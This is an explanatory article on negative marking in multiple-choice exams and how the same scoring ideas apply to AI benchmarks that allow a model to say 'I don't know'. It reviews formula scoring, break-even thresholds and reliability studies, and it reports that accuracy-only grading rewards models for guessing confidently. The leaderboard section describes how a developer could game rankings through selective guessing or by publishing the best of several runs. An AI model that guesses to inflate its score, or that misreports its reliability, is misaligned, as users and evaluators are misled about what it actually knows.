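# Negative Marking in Exams and the Scoring of AI Benchmarks That Allow Abstention

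## What is negative marking, and why has it become a question for AI benchmarks?

Negative marking is any scoring method that deducts marks for wrong answers. The usual alternative is number-right scoring, which gives one point for each correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A candidate then loses nothing by guessing, so a sensible candidate answers every question. Under negative marking, a wrong answer scores worse than a blank, so the candidate has to decide whether to answer. Declining to answer is called abstention. In an exam this means leaving a blank, and for an AI model it means giving a reply such as "I don't know".

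Exam designers have argued for about a century over whether to penalize wrong answers. Freeman's *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions* (1952) reviewed the experiments done by then and concluded that they supported no broad generalization. Developers now test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with question sets that resemble exams, and most of these use number-right scoring. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to AI by proposing that models be penalized for wrong answers too. The team, mostly from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, cited India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT and GRE as precedents.

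### The formula and where it came from

The classic form of negative marking for multiple-choice tests is formula scoring. The penalty depends on how many options each question offers: with C options, a wrong answer costs 1/(C − 1) of a mark. For a whole test this gives

FS = R − W/(C − 1)

where FS is the formula score, R the number of right answers and W the number of wrong ones. Blanks count as neither. The standard worked example comes from a teaching module for the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), an American professional body. Frary (1988), in *NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, takes a candidate who gets 25 right and 12 wrong and leaves 13 blank on a 50-question test with five options per question. The score is 25 − 12/4 = 22.

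The formula uses the number of wrong answers to estimate how many right answers were lucky guesses. Someone who guesses blindly among five options will, on average, get one right for every four wrong. Twelve wrong answers therefore suggest fifteen blind guesses, three of them right, so the formula subtracts three marks. A candidate who guesses blindly on all 40 questions of a four-option test can expect 10 right and 30 wrong, for a score of 10 − 30/3 = 0.

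Multiple-choice testing was new when this reasoning took hold. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces the format to a Kansas reading test of 1914 and to the intelligence tests that the US Army gave recruits from 1917. According to Frary, critics disliked the format because marks from guessing seemed ill-gotten and because scores came out higher than on comparable short-answer tests.

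*Formulas for Scoring Tests in Which the Maximum Amount of Chance Is Determined*, an early paper from the University of Oklahoma, calculates that a recruit who marked the Army Alpha examination at random could expect 25 points, the minimum for the army's grade of C−. On another popular intelligence scale, random marking earned 32 points, which the published norms translated into a mental age of 8.6 years. Testers at the time subtracted wrong answers from right ones on true-false tests but only counted right answers on everything else, a difference the paper treats as unjustified. For questions with one correct option out of n, its general rule subtracts the number of unmarked questions and nW/(n − 1) from the maximum score, where W is the number of wrong answers. This is equivalent to R − W/(n − 1), because the number of right answers, R, is the maximum score minus blanks and errors.

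All of this assumes that a candidate either knows an answer or guesses blindly. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called that assumption "usually totally implausible", although he defended formula scoring on a different assumption. Candidates often know enough to rule out a wrong option. Suppose a candidate cannot answer any of 15 four-option questions but can eliminate one wrong option on each. By guessing among the remaining three, the candidate can expect to get 5 right and 10 wrong, for a formula score of 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔. The same candidate would probably score zero on a fill-in-the-blank test.

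This is why Frary calls the procedure's older name, "correction for guessing", a misnomer. The corrected score does not estimate what a candidate would have got if guessing had been impossible. The formula also subtracts only the average gain from guessing, so it does not cancel an individual candidate's luck. Someone who guesses blindly on 15 five-option questions and gets 8 right still gains 6¼ marks after the penalty.

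If nobody leaves a blank on a test of N questions, then W = N − R and the formula becomes FS = (C × R − N)/(C − 1). This score rises linearly with R, so candidates rank the same as they would under number-right scoring. The penalty can change the ranking only when some candidates leave questions blank, so any effect of formula scoring comes from changing how people answer the exam.

### How a benchmark scores a reply

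An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed method of checking the results. Developers run a model on it and publish a score, which others use to compare models. Many benchmarks borrowed their format, and sometimes their questions, from human exams. By Balepur and colleagues' count, 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's published results for GPT-4 were multiple choice. Other benchmarks, such as SimpleQA with its 4,326 short factual questions, give no options to choose from.

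Multiple-choice replies can be checked by matching a letter. For open questions, a grader, often another language model, compares the reply with a reference answer. Each reply can then be marked as correct, wrong, or an abstention. The usual headline figure is accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, which is the same as number-right scoring. Abstentions count toward the total but not as correct, so "I don't know" lowers accuracy as much as a wrong answer does.

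OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, gives SimpleQA results for two of the company's smaller models:

| Reply | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstention | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but it gave a false answer to three questions in four. gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 46% of the questions it chose to answer, and o4-mini on 24%. If each error lost one mark, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini −51, both worse than the zero a model would earn by declining every question. The models differ in more than their readiness to guess, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of guessing. It does show that models with similar accuracy can differ almost threefold in how many errors they make.

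Grading by accuracy gives models an incentive to guess. If a model does not know someone's birthday, a guess has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while abstaining has none. Across a thousand such questions, guessing produces about three correct answers and 997 false ones, yet the guesser gets a higher accuracy score than a model that abstains every time. Kalai and colleagues show that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining never gives the best expected score, whatever the test taker believes about the possible answers. The proof, which they call trivial, is that some answer always has a greater than zero chance of being right.

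They use this to explain why models continue to hallucinate, that is, to state plausible falsehoods with confidence. Developers select and tune models by their scores, and a model that expresses uncertainty scores lower than an otherwise identical one that always guesses, so the habit of guessing survives later training. The arithmetic is sound, but how much of the hallucination in real models comes from scoreboards has to be measured. A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), adds an experiment in which the prompt states the scoring rule.

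OpenAI argues that some questions will always lack an answer that the model can find, either because the information is unavailable or because the question is ambiguous. Scoring by accuracy will keep rewarding guesses on those questions even as models improve, though OpenAI acknowledges that some models already come close to 100% on SimpleQA.

### Reliability, validity and calibration

Reliability is the consistency of scores when the measurement is repeated. Livingston (2018), in *Test Reliability*, considers consistency across different occasions, editions of a test and markers. If a class takes two equivalent chemistry papers a week apart and finishes in nearly the same order both times, the scores are reliable. Lucky guesses reduce reliability because a student who guesses well on one paper may not do so on the next.

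NCME's *Assessment Glossary* defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a specific interpretation of test scores for a given use. The same test can therefore be more valid for one use than for another. For example, a vocabulary quiz may be a good guide to how many French words a pupil knows but a poor guide to whether the pupil can hold a conversation.

The construct is what a test is meant to measure, and construct-irrelevant variance is differences in scores that come from anything else. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, give the example of verbal skill in a test of mathematical computation, where a weak reader loses marks on wordy problems. They class this as a threat to validity. It rarely figures in estimates of reliability, because the weak reader loses those marks at every sitting and the scores stay consistent.

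Negative marking can introduce this kind of problem. If two candidates know equally much, but one leaves a blank whenever in doubt and the other answers anyway, their scores will differ because of temperament. If each behaves the same way every time, the difference may make the scores look more reliable while making them less valid as a measure of knowledge. Negative marking can also make scores less reliable but more valid. An early manual, *Procedures in employment psychology*, cites two studies in which right-minus-wrong scoring was less reliable than counting right answers, and another in which it was more valid in four examinations out of five.

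Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of being right. Kalai and colleagues explain it with an example from the statistician Philip Dawid. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Likewise, a calibrated model that says it is 70% sure of each of a hundred answers will get about seventy right. Exam specialists also use the word for other things, including training markers and linking scores on different tests, but AI researchers use it in the forecasting sense. Calibration matters for abstention because a test taker who misjudges the chance of being right will leave the wrong questions blank.

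### Two purposes of a penalty

A penalty for wrong answers can be used to take luck out of scores or to discourage answers that are probably wrong. People easily confuse these aims because both involve less guessing, but they require different penalties.

Formula scoring serves the first purpose. Frary states explicitly that it is not meant to deter guesses from candidates who can rule out an option, and most instructions for such tests encourage those guesses. This applies even to a candidate who eliminates one option out of five and guesses among the other four, and so will be wrong three times in four. The size of the penalty depends only on the number of options, not on the harm a wrong answer would cause.

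For Kalai and colleagues, the penalty should depend on how much worse an error is than no answer. In the *Nature* version, they observe that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less damage than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator, and that a score should ideally reflect such differences. If an error loses three marks, answering raises the expected score only for someone who is more than 75% sure, so the candidate with four options left should leave the question blank.

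The difference is widest on open questions. If a birthday is treated as a question with 365 options, formula scoring takes off only 1/364 of a mark for a wrong date, because blind guesses almost never succeed. The Oklahoma paper argued that counting right answers is the only practical method for open questions, since nobody can say how many options a candidate has in mind when asked for the capital of Pennsylvania. Even where the options can be counted, the correction stops mattering at about fifty per question, when a score of 25 right out of 50 falls only to 24.5. If luck were the only concern, a benchmark such as SimpleQA would need no penalty, so the case for one has to rest on the harm of confident errors. On multiple-choice benchmarks, both reasons apply. Balepur and colleagues recommend negative marking there partly to curb lucky or shortcut guesses and partly to reward models that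 abstain when they lack the knowledge to answer.

Evidence that a penalty serves one of these purposes does not show that it serves the other. A penalty meant to reduce the effect of luck works if it makes scores more reliable or a more valid measure of knowledge. A penalty meant to discourage probable errors works if test takers withhold their bad answers and still give their good ones, even if their scores then become a worse measure of how much they know.

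## When does it pay to leave a question blank?

Suppose a right answer earns one mark, a blank earns nothing and a wrong answer costs L marks. A candidate whose answer has probability p of being right can expect to gain

p − L(1 − p)

by giving it. Answering pays when this is above zero, which means when p is greater than L/(1 + L). That break-even probability is the threshold, t. A test designer who starts from the threshold can work back to the penalty, L = t/(1 − t).

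| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Threshold (t) | Expected marks from an answer with a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.60 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.00 |

High thresholds need steep penalties. The penalty is 1 mark when t is 0.5, 3 marks when it is 0.75 and 9 marks when it is 0.9. Kalai and colleagues suggest these three values as natural thresholds for AI benchmarks. Their preprint lists the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds.

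The expected gain also equals (1 + L)(p − t). Someone ten percentage points above the threshold gains 0.2 marks on average by answering when L is 1, and a full mark when L is 9. Someone ten points below it loses the same amounts, so misjudging one's chances loses more marks as the penalty grows.

The threshold applies to each question separately, not to a test taker's overall record. Horokh and Rizzo (2026), in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, describe an evaluation in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. They say that a model with accuracy above 50% then has an incentive to guess. That holds if the model cannot tell which of its answers are more likely to be right. If it can, it should still abstain on any question where its chance of being right is below 50%,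 even if it gets 80% of the whole test right.

### Rewarding blanks instead of penalizing errors

A test can create the same incentive without deducting marks. If a right answer earns one mark, a wrong answer zero and a blank t marks, then answering has a higher expected score than leaving a blank when p, the probability of being right, is greater than t. The threshold is the same when a blank earns zero and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) marks.

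The final scores also carry the same information. With R right answers, W wrong answers and B blanks on a test of N questions,

R + tB = tN + (1 − t)(R − LW)

The left side is the score with a reward for blanks, and the last bracket is the score with a penalty for errors. Since t and N are the same for everyone, switching between them only rescales and shifts the scores. The candidate with 25 right, 12 wrong and 13 blank on 50 five-option questions had a formula score of 22. With a reward of 1/5 per blank, the score is 25 + 13/5 = 27.6. The right side gives 10 + 0.8 × 22, which is also 27.6. The switch doesn't change the candidates' ranking, provided that everyone answers the same questions under both rules.

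Massengill and Shuford (1966), in *A Logical Analysis of Guessing*, treated a penalty for wrong answers and a reward for blanks as interchangeable, rewriting the penalty as a reward of 1/m for skipping a question with m options. *Penalties in multiple-choice and true-false questions* states more generally that changing the size of the penalty changes only the reward for a blank. If the worst possible result on a question counts as 0 and the best as 1, a blank is worth L/(1 + L), where L is the penalty for a wrong answer. A blank is therefore worth the same as a wrong answer when there is no penalty, and its value approaches that of a right answer as the penalty grows.

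Exam boards and teachers have used a wide range of values. The review *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items* lists 21 methods, with scores for a single question running from −3 to +1. None deducts marks for a blank, and two award 0.7. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores nothing, awarding 0.7 for a blank has the same effect as a penalty of 2⅓ for a wrong answer.

The equivalence is arithmetic, but people may react differently to a reward than to a penalty. *Prospect Theory Analysis of Guessing in Multiple Choice Tests* (Bereby-Meyer and colleagues, 2002) examined how a rule's framing affects the certainty people want before they answer.

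### Why formula scoring never makes a blank the better choice

Formula scoring sets the penalty for a wrong answer, L, at 1/(C − 1) for a question with C options. The threshold L/(1 + L) is then 1/C, which is the chance that a blind guess is correct. A candidate who can rule out even one wrong option therefore has a better chance than the threshold and should answer.

In Frary's example of 15 four-option questions with one option eliminated on each, a guess gains an average of 1/3 − (1/3)(2/3), or 1/9 of a mark, for a total of 1⅔ marks. If a candidate can rule out k of C options, the average gain per question is k/[(C − 1)(C − k)]. Eliminating two options out of five gains 1/6 of a mark per question, or four marks over 24 questions. These are averages, and the candidate in Frary's example still has about a one in five chance of getting three or fewer right and losing marks overall.

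For many years the instructions on such tests told candidates not to guess when unsure. According to Frary, the psychometrician Frederick Davis objected in 1967 that candidates who ignored this advice would probably outscore equally able candidates who followed it. Davis proposed telling candidates to answer whenever they could eliminate an option or had a hunch, and to leave a question blank only if they would be guessing wildly among all the options.

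Even that last piece of advice does not raise the expected score. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, showed that for a rational candidate who wants to maximize the expected score, answering is always at least as good as omitting. A candidate's probabilities for the C options must add up to 1, so the most likely option always reaches the threshold of 1/C. Answering is better if that option's probability is above 1/C, and is worth the same as omitting if all the options seem equally likely. Massengill and Shuford had reached this result in 1966 by plotting every possible division of confidence among three options as a point in a triangle. Under formula scoring, skipping matched the best answer only at the center, where confidence was equal in all three.

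Formula scoring thus removes the reward for blind guessing but gives no reason to avoid it. Budescu and Bar-Hillel, whom Andrà and Magnano (2011) quote in *Multiple-choice math tests*, concluded that a penalty has to exceed 1/(C − 1) to discourage guessing. Actual exams sometimes set penalties above or below that level. The University of Sussex's *Guessing and Gender Bias in Multiple-Choice Quizzes with Negative Marking* describes quizzes that gave 5 marks for a right answer, deducted 2 for a wrong one and gave nothing for a blank. The penalty was therefore 0.4 of the value of a right answer, and answering raised the expected score only if the chance of being right was above 2/7, or about 29%. A blind guess among four options loses a quarter of a mark on average, so a student with no idea should leave the question blank, but one who can rule out an option has a 33% chance of being right and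 should answer.

Under number-right scoring, L is zero, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than a blank. Kalai and colleagues state this formally as Observation 1 of their preprint, for a test taker who knows that every abstention scores 0 and that some other reply scores 1, but not which one. Massengill and Shuford likewise advised exam candidates never to skip a question under number-right scoring. Kalai and colleagues add that the result also covers models that can search the web, because the grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing reliable.

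Budescu and Bar-Hillel's argument relies on the best option having at least a 1/C chance of being correct, and open questions have no such minimum. A penalty of 1/3 therefore never gives a reason to leave a four-option question blank, but it does give one on an open question when the best answer has less than a 25% chance of being correct. Observation 1 applies to both formats because it holds for any chance above zero.

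### Misinformation and misjudged confidence

So far p has been the true chance of being right, but candidates have to act on what they believe, which is sometimes false. Frary considers a candidate who is sure that the correct option is wrong. If this candidate follows the instructions and guesses among the other options, they are certain to lose marks, while an equally misinformed candidate who is too timid to guess loses nothing.

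Guessing becomes worse than leaving the questions blank if enough of the eliminations are wrong. Suppose the candidate has ruled out the correct option on five of the 15 questions. Guessing on the other ten still gains a total of 10/9 of a mark on average, but guessing on the five loses 5/3, for a net loss of 5/9. Guessing breaks even when three in four eliminations are right. Crossing out one of four options at random would also leave the correct answer in three times in four, so guessing after an elimination raises the expected score as long as the eliminations are better than random.

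Students can do worse on some questions than they would by guessing at random. Andrà and Magnano point out that the wrong options in mathematics tests often match the results of typical mistakes, so a student who makes such a mistake finds the result among the options. They analyzed entrance tests at the University of Turin, where each question had four options and wrong answers carried no penalty. One statistical model assumed that even the weakest students would get a quarter of the questions right by guessing. This assumption lowered the estimated reliability on two sets of mathematics questions, from 0.954 to 0.944 and from 0.930 to 0.915, but raised it from 0.957 to 0.979 on a set of questions about Italian vocabulary and grammar. This fits their suggestion that students guess less when a question requires reasoning than when it requires memory. Andrà and Magnano call the results preliminary,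 and blanks may explain part of the difference, since nobody had told the students to answer every question.

Misjudged confidence matters only when it puts a candidate on the wrong side of the threshold. Under formula scoring, a candidate who answers a four-option question they should have left blank loses at most 1/3 of a mark, and loses that much only if the answer is sure to be wrong. Leaving the question blank when they would certainly have been right loses a whole mark. Andrà and Magnano warn that candidates with little self-confidence may omit a question even after finding the correct answer, because they do not feel completely sure. Frary adds that in a number of studies, candidates who went back to questions they had omitted got more of them right than chance would predict.

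A high penalty creates the opposite risk. Suppose a model gives each of its answers 95% confidence but is right only 70% of the time. If each error loses one mark, the model still gains 0.4 marks per answer on average. If each error loses nine, its confidence implies an average gain of half a mark per answer, but it actually loses two.

Many people leave blanks even when no reasonable belief could justify it. In 1984, shortly after the GRE, the American test for graduate school, switched to number-right scoring, which doesn't penalize wrong answers, only 44% of candidates answered every question and about 5% omitted 20 or more, according to figures that Andrà and Magnano cite. The blogger Yvain describes a smaller case in *Shut Up And Guess* (2009). Exams in Yvain's course had 150 true-false questions, with one mark for a right answer and half a mark off for a wrong one. The threshold for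 answering was a 1/3 chance of being right, and a blind guess has a 1/2 chance, so each guess gained a quarter of a mark on average. A friend who left thirty questions blank gave up an average of 7½ marks, or 5% of the total. Yvain explained this to about five classmates and persuaded none of them. Some replied that they expected to get most of their guesses wrong, although on a true-false question that would be a reason to give the opposite answer. Yvain blamed loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than gains.

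### Pass marks

A candidate who reasons well may also want something other than the highest expected score. Take someone who is sure of 48 marks, needs 50 to pass, and has two four-option questions left on which every option looks equally likely. Leaving both blank guarantees failure, while guessing both gives a 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 chance of passing. The size of the penalty doesn't change that chance, because one wrong answer already puts 50 out of reach. Guessing is therefore the right choice at any L for someone who cares only about passing.

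The penalty starts to matter when more questions remain. With six such questions instead of two, the same candidate's best plan under both number-right and formula scoring is to guess all six, which gives about a 47% chance of passing under number-right scoring and about 17% under formula scoring. If an error costs a full mark, the best plan is to guess only two, and the chance is back to 1/16. A larger penalty cannot reduce it further, since the candidate can always guess just two questions and pass if both are right.

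A candidate who already has 50 marks faces the opposite incentive. Leaving the remaining questions blank guarantees a pass, and any guess that could cost marks puts that pass at risk. Yvain concedes this exception but thinks it rarely applies, because candidates cannot work out their score that precisely during an exam. The risk would also have been small in Yvain's course, where thirty blind guesses had only about a 2% chance of ending in a net loss. The logic is easier to apply when a candidate is far behind. Frary's self-test for teachers includes a candidate who needs a score well above what their ability would predict, and the correct advice is to guess at every opportunity. Under formula scoring, blind guesses leave the average score unchanged but widen the range of possible results, which helps only those who would otherwise fail.

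A floor under the total score has a similar effect. In the Sussex quizzes the total could not fall below zero, so a student who knew nothing could expect to score slightly above zero by guessing on every question, even though each guess on its own had a negative expected value.

Budescu and Bar-Hillel argued for dropping penalties because of these complications. They said it is very hard to write adequate instructions for candidates who are not fully rational or who have other goals, and that even advising candidates to answer when they have partial knowledge is problematic, although this advice generally helps. Under number-right scoring, an answer can never lower the total, so "answer everything" is good advice for the timid, the misinformed and anyone worried about a pass mark. In *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests* (2004), they and the psychologist Yigal Attali went further, calling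 formula scoring an "irrational" practice that does not eliminate the guessing problem.

The simulations in *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests*, however, favor a relatively high penalty for wrong answers, even when there is a pass mark. The penalty put risk-averse students at a disadvantage, but this effect was small compared with the measurement error the penalty prevented. The case for number-right scoring also assumes that omissions should be avoided, whereas some benchmarks are meant to reward models for abstaining when they do not know the answer. Number-right scoring defeats that purpose because abstaining can never score higher than guessing.

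### First place on a leaderboard

A leaderboard ranks AI models by their benchmark scores. For a developer who cares only about being first, the leading rival's score works like a pass mark, because finishing tenth is no worse than finishing second. A developer who is g marks short can always have the model guess on g questions. If each guess has probability p of being right, the plan succeeds with probability p to the power g, whatever the penalty. With four options per question, a developer who is two marks short has a 1 in 16 chance, the same as the exam candidate, and one who is six marks short has a 1 in 4,096 chance.

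The incentive to guess never quite disappears, but on a long benchmark the penalty determines whether it matters. Suppose a model trails a rival by five marks, and there are 300 four-option questions on which it can only guess blindly and the rival abstained. Under plain accuracy, guessing on all of them adds 75 marks on average, so the model will almost certainly overtake the rival. Under formula scoring, guessing adds nothing on average, but the standard deviation is ten marks, so the model comes out ahead about one time in three. If each error loses a full mark, guessing on all 300 loses 150 marks on average. The model then has the best chance of overtaking if it guesses on only about ten questions, and that chance is roughly 1 in 2,400.

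Unlike an exam candidate, a developer can improve these odds by running the benchmark several times and publishing the best result. Five independent attempts would raise the one-in-three chance under formula scoring to about 85%. With a penalty of a full mark, they would raise the chance only to about 1 in 500. Averaging the runs instead would remove most of this advantage.

Guessing is harder to deter in a close contest. If two models are tied for first place, one extra blind guess on a four-option question gives the guessing model a 25% chance of taking the lead, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. The developer of a model that is already ahead should instead have it abstain on doubtful questions, provided that rivals cannot catch up by answering their own doubtful questions.

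## Do penalties make exam scores more reliable or more valid?

The main theoretical defense of formula scoring comes from the psychometrician Frederic Lord, who published it as a report in 1974 and as a journal article in 1975. Lord assumed that candidates skip only the questions on which they would otherwise have guessed blindly, though they may have any amount of partial knowledge on the questions they answer. If this is true, formula scores measure ability more accurately than number-right scores. Lord called for experiments to test this assumption, and several researchers have since run them.

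### Lord's argument

A hypothetical candidate takes the same test twice, first with formula scoring and then with number-right scoring, and remembers nothing of the first attempt. The test has N questions with C options each. Under formula scoring, the candidate leaves M questions blank and gets a formula score of F. Under number-right scoring, the candidate gives the same answers but guesses blindly on the M blank questions and gets G of them right.

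To compare the two results, convert the number-right score R to the formula scale with the rule for a test without blanks, (C × R − N)/(C − 1). Some algebra then gives

(C × R − N)/(C − 1) = F + (C × G − M)/(C − 1)

The last term depends only on luck. A blind guesser gets M/C guesses right on average, which makes the term zero, so both methods give the same score on average. In a single sitting the term can be positive or negative, and its variance is M/(C − 1). The converted number-right score is therefore the formula score plus random noise, unless the candidate has no blanks to fill.

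The candidate with 25 right, 12 wrong and 13 blank on 50 five-option questions had a formula score of 22. If this candidate fills the blanks with blind guesses, the converted score still averages 22, but its standard deviation is 1.8 marks, and about one time in three it differs from 22 by two marks or more. On a true-false test, the standard deviation from 13 blind guesses would be 3.6 marks.

Andrà and Magnano derive the same relationship between the average scores and conclude that formula scoring is pointless if Lord is right, because it only rescales everyone's expected result. This overlooks how much a candidate's score can vary by chance around the expected result. Lord's case rests on that variation, which matters because candidates usually sit an exam only once.

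The noise from guessing also varies between candidates. Weaker candidates leave more questions blank when wrong answers are penalized, so the penalty removes more luck from their scores. *Relative Efficiency of Number-Right and Formula Scores* (Lord, 1974) gives a formula for comparing the two scoring methods at each level of ability.

The effect of penalties can look small or large depending on how it is measured. In *Formula Scoring and Validity* (1962), Lord calculated that giving up formula scoring usually lowers validity only slightly when measured as a correlation. The loss can look larger when measured by the number of extra questions needed to make up for it. The same is true of reliability. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, the standard way to predict how reliability grows with test length, raising reliability from 0.88 to 0.90 takes 23% more questions.

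### Do people leave only blind guesses blank?

Researchers can test Lord's assumption by finding out how candidates would have answered the questions they left blank. If the candidates had no knowledge, they should get one in C right. A higher rate means they knew something and formula scoring lost them marks.

Two studies from 1977, as Frary summarizes them, found higher rates. Rowley and Traub presented data suggesting that people who believe they know nothing about a question still answer it correctly more often than chance would predict. Cross and Frary had one group answer, under number-right instructions, the questions they had omitted under formula scoring. The group also did better than chance, and how much each person gained was related to their personality. Rowley and Traub pointed out that even a few such people create a problem, because their scores then partly measure something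 other than what the test-maker intended.

William Angoff and William Schrader reached the opposite conclusion in research for the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which also published Lord's reports. They gave different instructions to equivalent groups and compared the formula scores, rather than sending people back to their own blanks. If blanks conceal knowledge, the group told to answer everything should score higher. The study covered the verbal section of the SAT, a chemistry test and the GMAT, the business school admission test. Angoff and Schrader (1981), in *A Study of Alternative Methods for Equating Rights Scores to Formula Scores*, found that formula scores were directly comparable under either set of instructions. In a 1984 article, they concluded that there was no reason to think candidates would have done better than chance on the questions they omitted.

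Mark Albanese reanalyzed the data in 1986 and disagreed. According to Frary's summary, Albanese estimated that success on omitted questions had been above chance in one phase of the study, and raised concerns about the use of volunteers and contamination between the two sets of instructions. In *A Rejoinder to Albanese, 'The Correction for Guessing'* (1986), Angoff and Schrader replied that excluding volunteers would rule out virtually all experiments of this kind. They also found that the index Albanese had devised for the reanalysis had serious statistical flaws and gave uninterpretable results in small samples.

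The two kinds of experiment may conflict less than they seem to. Suppose candidates leave six questions blank on a test of 80 five-option questions, and would have got 30% of those six right, compared with 20% by random guessing. Answering them would raise the average formula score by only three-quarters of a mark. A comparison of group averages could easily miss that gain, while an experiment that looks only at the omitted questions would find a success rate 1.5 times the rate expected from guessing. However, candidates who return to their blanks get a second look at them, which may improve their answers.

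Averages can also hide opposite errors. A timid candidate may skip questions they would mostly have answered correctly, while a misinformed one may skip questions they would mostly have got wrong. Their combined accuracy on the skipped questions could exactly match chance even though neither fits Lord's description. Koball investigated this possibility in a 1988 doctoral thesis at Virginia Tech, *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring*. Koball combined the earlier designs, added questions written to be obscure, and asked candidates about their attitudes and strategies. The results led to a closer study of people's tendency to omit answers, in which Koball calculated how far the responses to each question supported Lord's premise.

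Muijtjens, van Mameren and colleagues (1999), in *The effect of a 'don't know' option on test scores*, gave medical students at Maastricht University two true-false tests with a "don't know" option, then asked them to replace every "don't know" with an answer. Blind guessing would have got half of these right, but the students got 54.5% right on one test and 55.9% on the other. Their scores, counted as right minus wrong, rose by an average of 2.5% and 3.4%, which implies that they had originally chosen "don't know" on more than a quarter of the questions. The standard deviation of the scores was 11%, so using the option lowered the average student's score by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation.

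Lord's assumption is therefore a fair approximation, but not strictly true. People mostly leave questions blank because they don't know the answer, but they also skip some they know something about, and the proportions differ from person to person.

### What happened to reliability

If penalties prevent many lucky guesses but also a few answers based on knowledge, formula scoring could make scores either more or less reliable, and experiments have found both. Diamond and Evans's 1973 review described a wide range of seemingly contradictory results and flaws in the methods behind them. Reliability rose in Keislar's 1953 study of true-false tests but fell in a 1969 study of a vocabulary test by Traub, Hambleton and Singh. Andrà and Magnano cite a 1973 study by Patnaik and Traub that found higher internal consistency with formula-weighted scores, and a 1970 study by Hambleton, Roberts and Traub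 that found no significant increase. Frary's 1982 simulation of moderately difficult tests without time pressure showed no discernible advantage in reliability or validity from formula scoring.

Lord's formula helps to explain the inconsistency, because the noise that a penalty can remove depends on how many blind guesses there would otherwise be. Frary argues that formula scoring will make little difference if few candidates know nothing about many of the questions, or if candidates ignore the instructions and guess anyway. In most classroom tests, reasonably well-taught students leave few blanks. Frary would consider formula scoring mainly for speed tests, where candidates who run out of time would otherwise mark the remaining questions at random, and for difficult tests with a low pass mark, where candidates good enough to pass may have no idea about many of the questions.

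The Maastricht study and a second experiment with Dutch medical students show how far results can differ even in similar settings. The second, *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* (Cecilio-Fernandes, Medema and colleagues, 2017), involved 298 students in their second to fourth years at four medical schools. The questions came from the Dutch progress test, a 200-question exam that covers everything a graduating doctor should know and that students at every stage take four times a year. The researchers made two matched tests of 100 questions. One group of 153 students took the first test with formula scoring and the second with number-right scoring, and the other 145 did the reverse.

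| Experiment | Reliability, formula scoring | Reliability, number-right scoring | Extra questions the less reliable method would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maastricht, first test | 0.72 | 0.66 | 32% |
| Maastricht, second test | 0.74 | 0.66 | 47% |
| Four schools, first test | 0.73 | 0.80 | 48% |
| Four schools, second test | 0.77 | 0.82 | 36% |

The last column applies the Spearman–Brown formula. The differences are large, and they point in opposite directions.

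One likely reason is that the Maastricht questions were true-false, the format in which blind guessing adds the most noise. On a 100-question test of that kind, replacing 28 blanks with blind guesses would add a standard deviation of 5.3 marks, about twice what students lost on average by not answering. The progress test has questions with up to five options, and a blind guess among five adds only a quarter as much variance as one between two. The Maastricht design also came close to Lord's thought experiment. Each student's two sets of answers differed only where a guess had replaced a "don't know", so the comparison isolates the effect of those guesses. Even there, formula scoring had a smaller advantage when Muijtjens and colleagues considered only questions close to the core of the course, with 0.81 against 0.77 on one test and 0.75 against 0.70 on the other.

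The newer study, by Cecilio-Fernandes and colleagues, also measured reliability differently. It used a Rasch model, which estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of answers. For the formula-scored tests, the model ranked a correct answer highest, a "don't know" second and a wrong answer lowest. The reliability figures are for these estimates of ability, not for the marks students would have received.

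The researchers first removed questions that did not fit the expected order, for example because students who got them wrong were on average more able than those who got them right. The two formula-scored tests had 16 and 20 such questions, but each number-right test had only six. If each test lost only its own faulty questions, the formula-scored tests ended up shorter, which would account for about a third of the reliability gap on the first test and half on the second.

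On 25 of the 36 faulty questions from the formula-scored tests, students who answered wrongly were on average more able than those who chose "don't know". This doesn't necessarily mean there was anything wrong with the questions. The abler students may have had enough partial knowledge to make a reasonable attempt but got the answer wrong, while weaker students didn't try. Formula scoring then gave the weaker group the better mark.

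Neither experiment answers the question for all exams. The Maastricht result is good evidence that removing blind guesses can make a true-false test more reliable. The later result suggests that this benefit can disappear when questions have more options and students differ in how they use "don't know". Inexperience is an unlikely explanation for the later result, because participants had taken tests under both scoring methods at least five times. However, they were volunteers in a somewhat artificial setting.

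### How a more reliable score can be less valid

Even when penalties make scores more reliable, the scores may not measure knowledge any better, because consistent differences in test-takers' willingness to answer also raise reliability.

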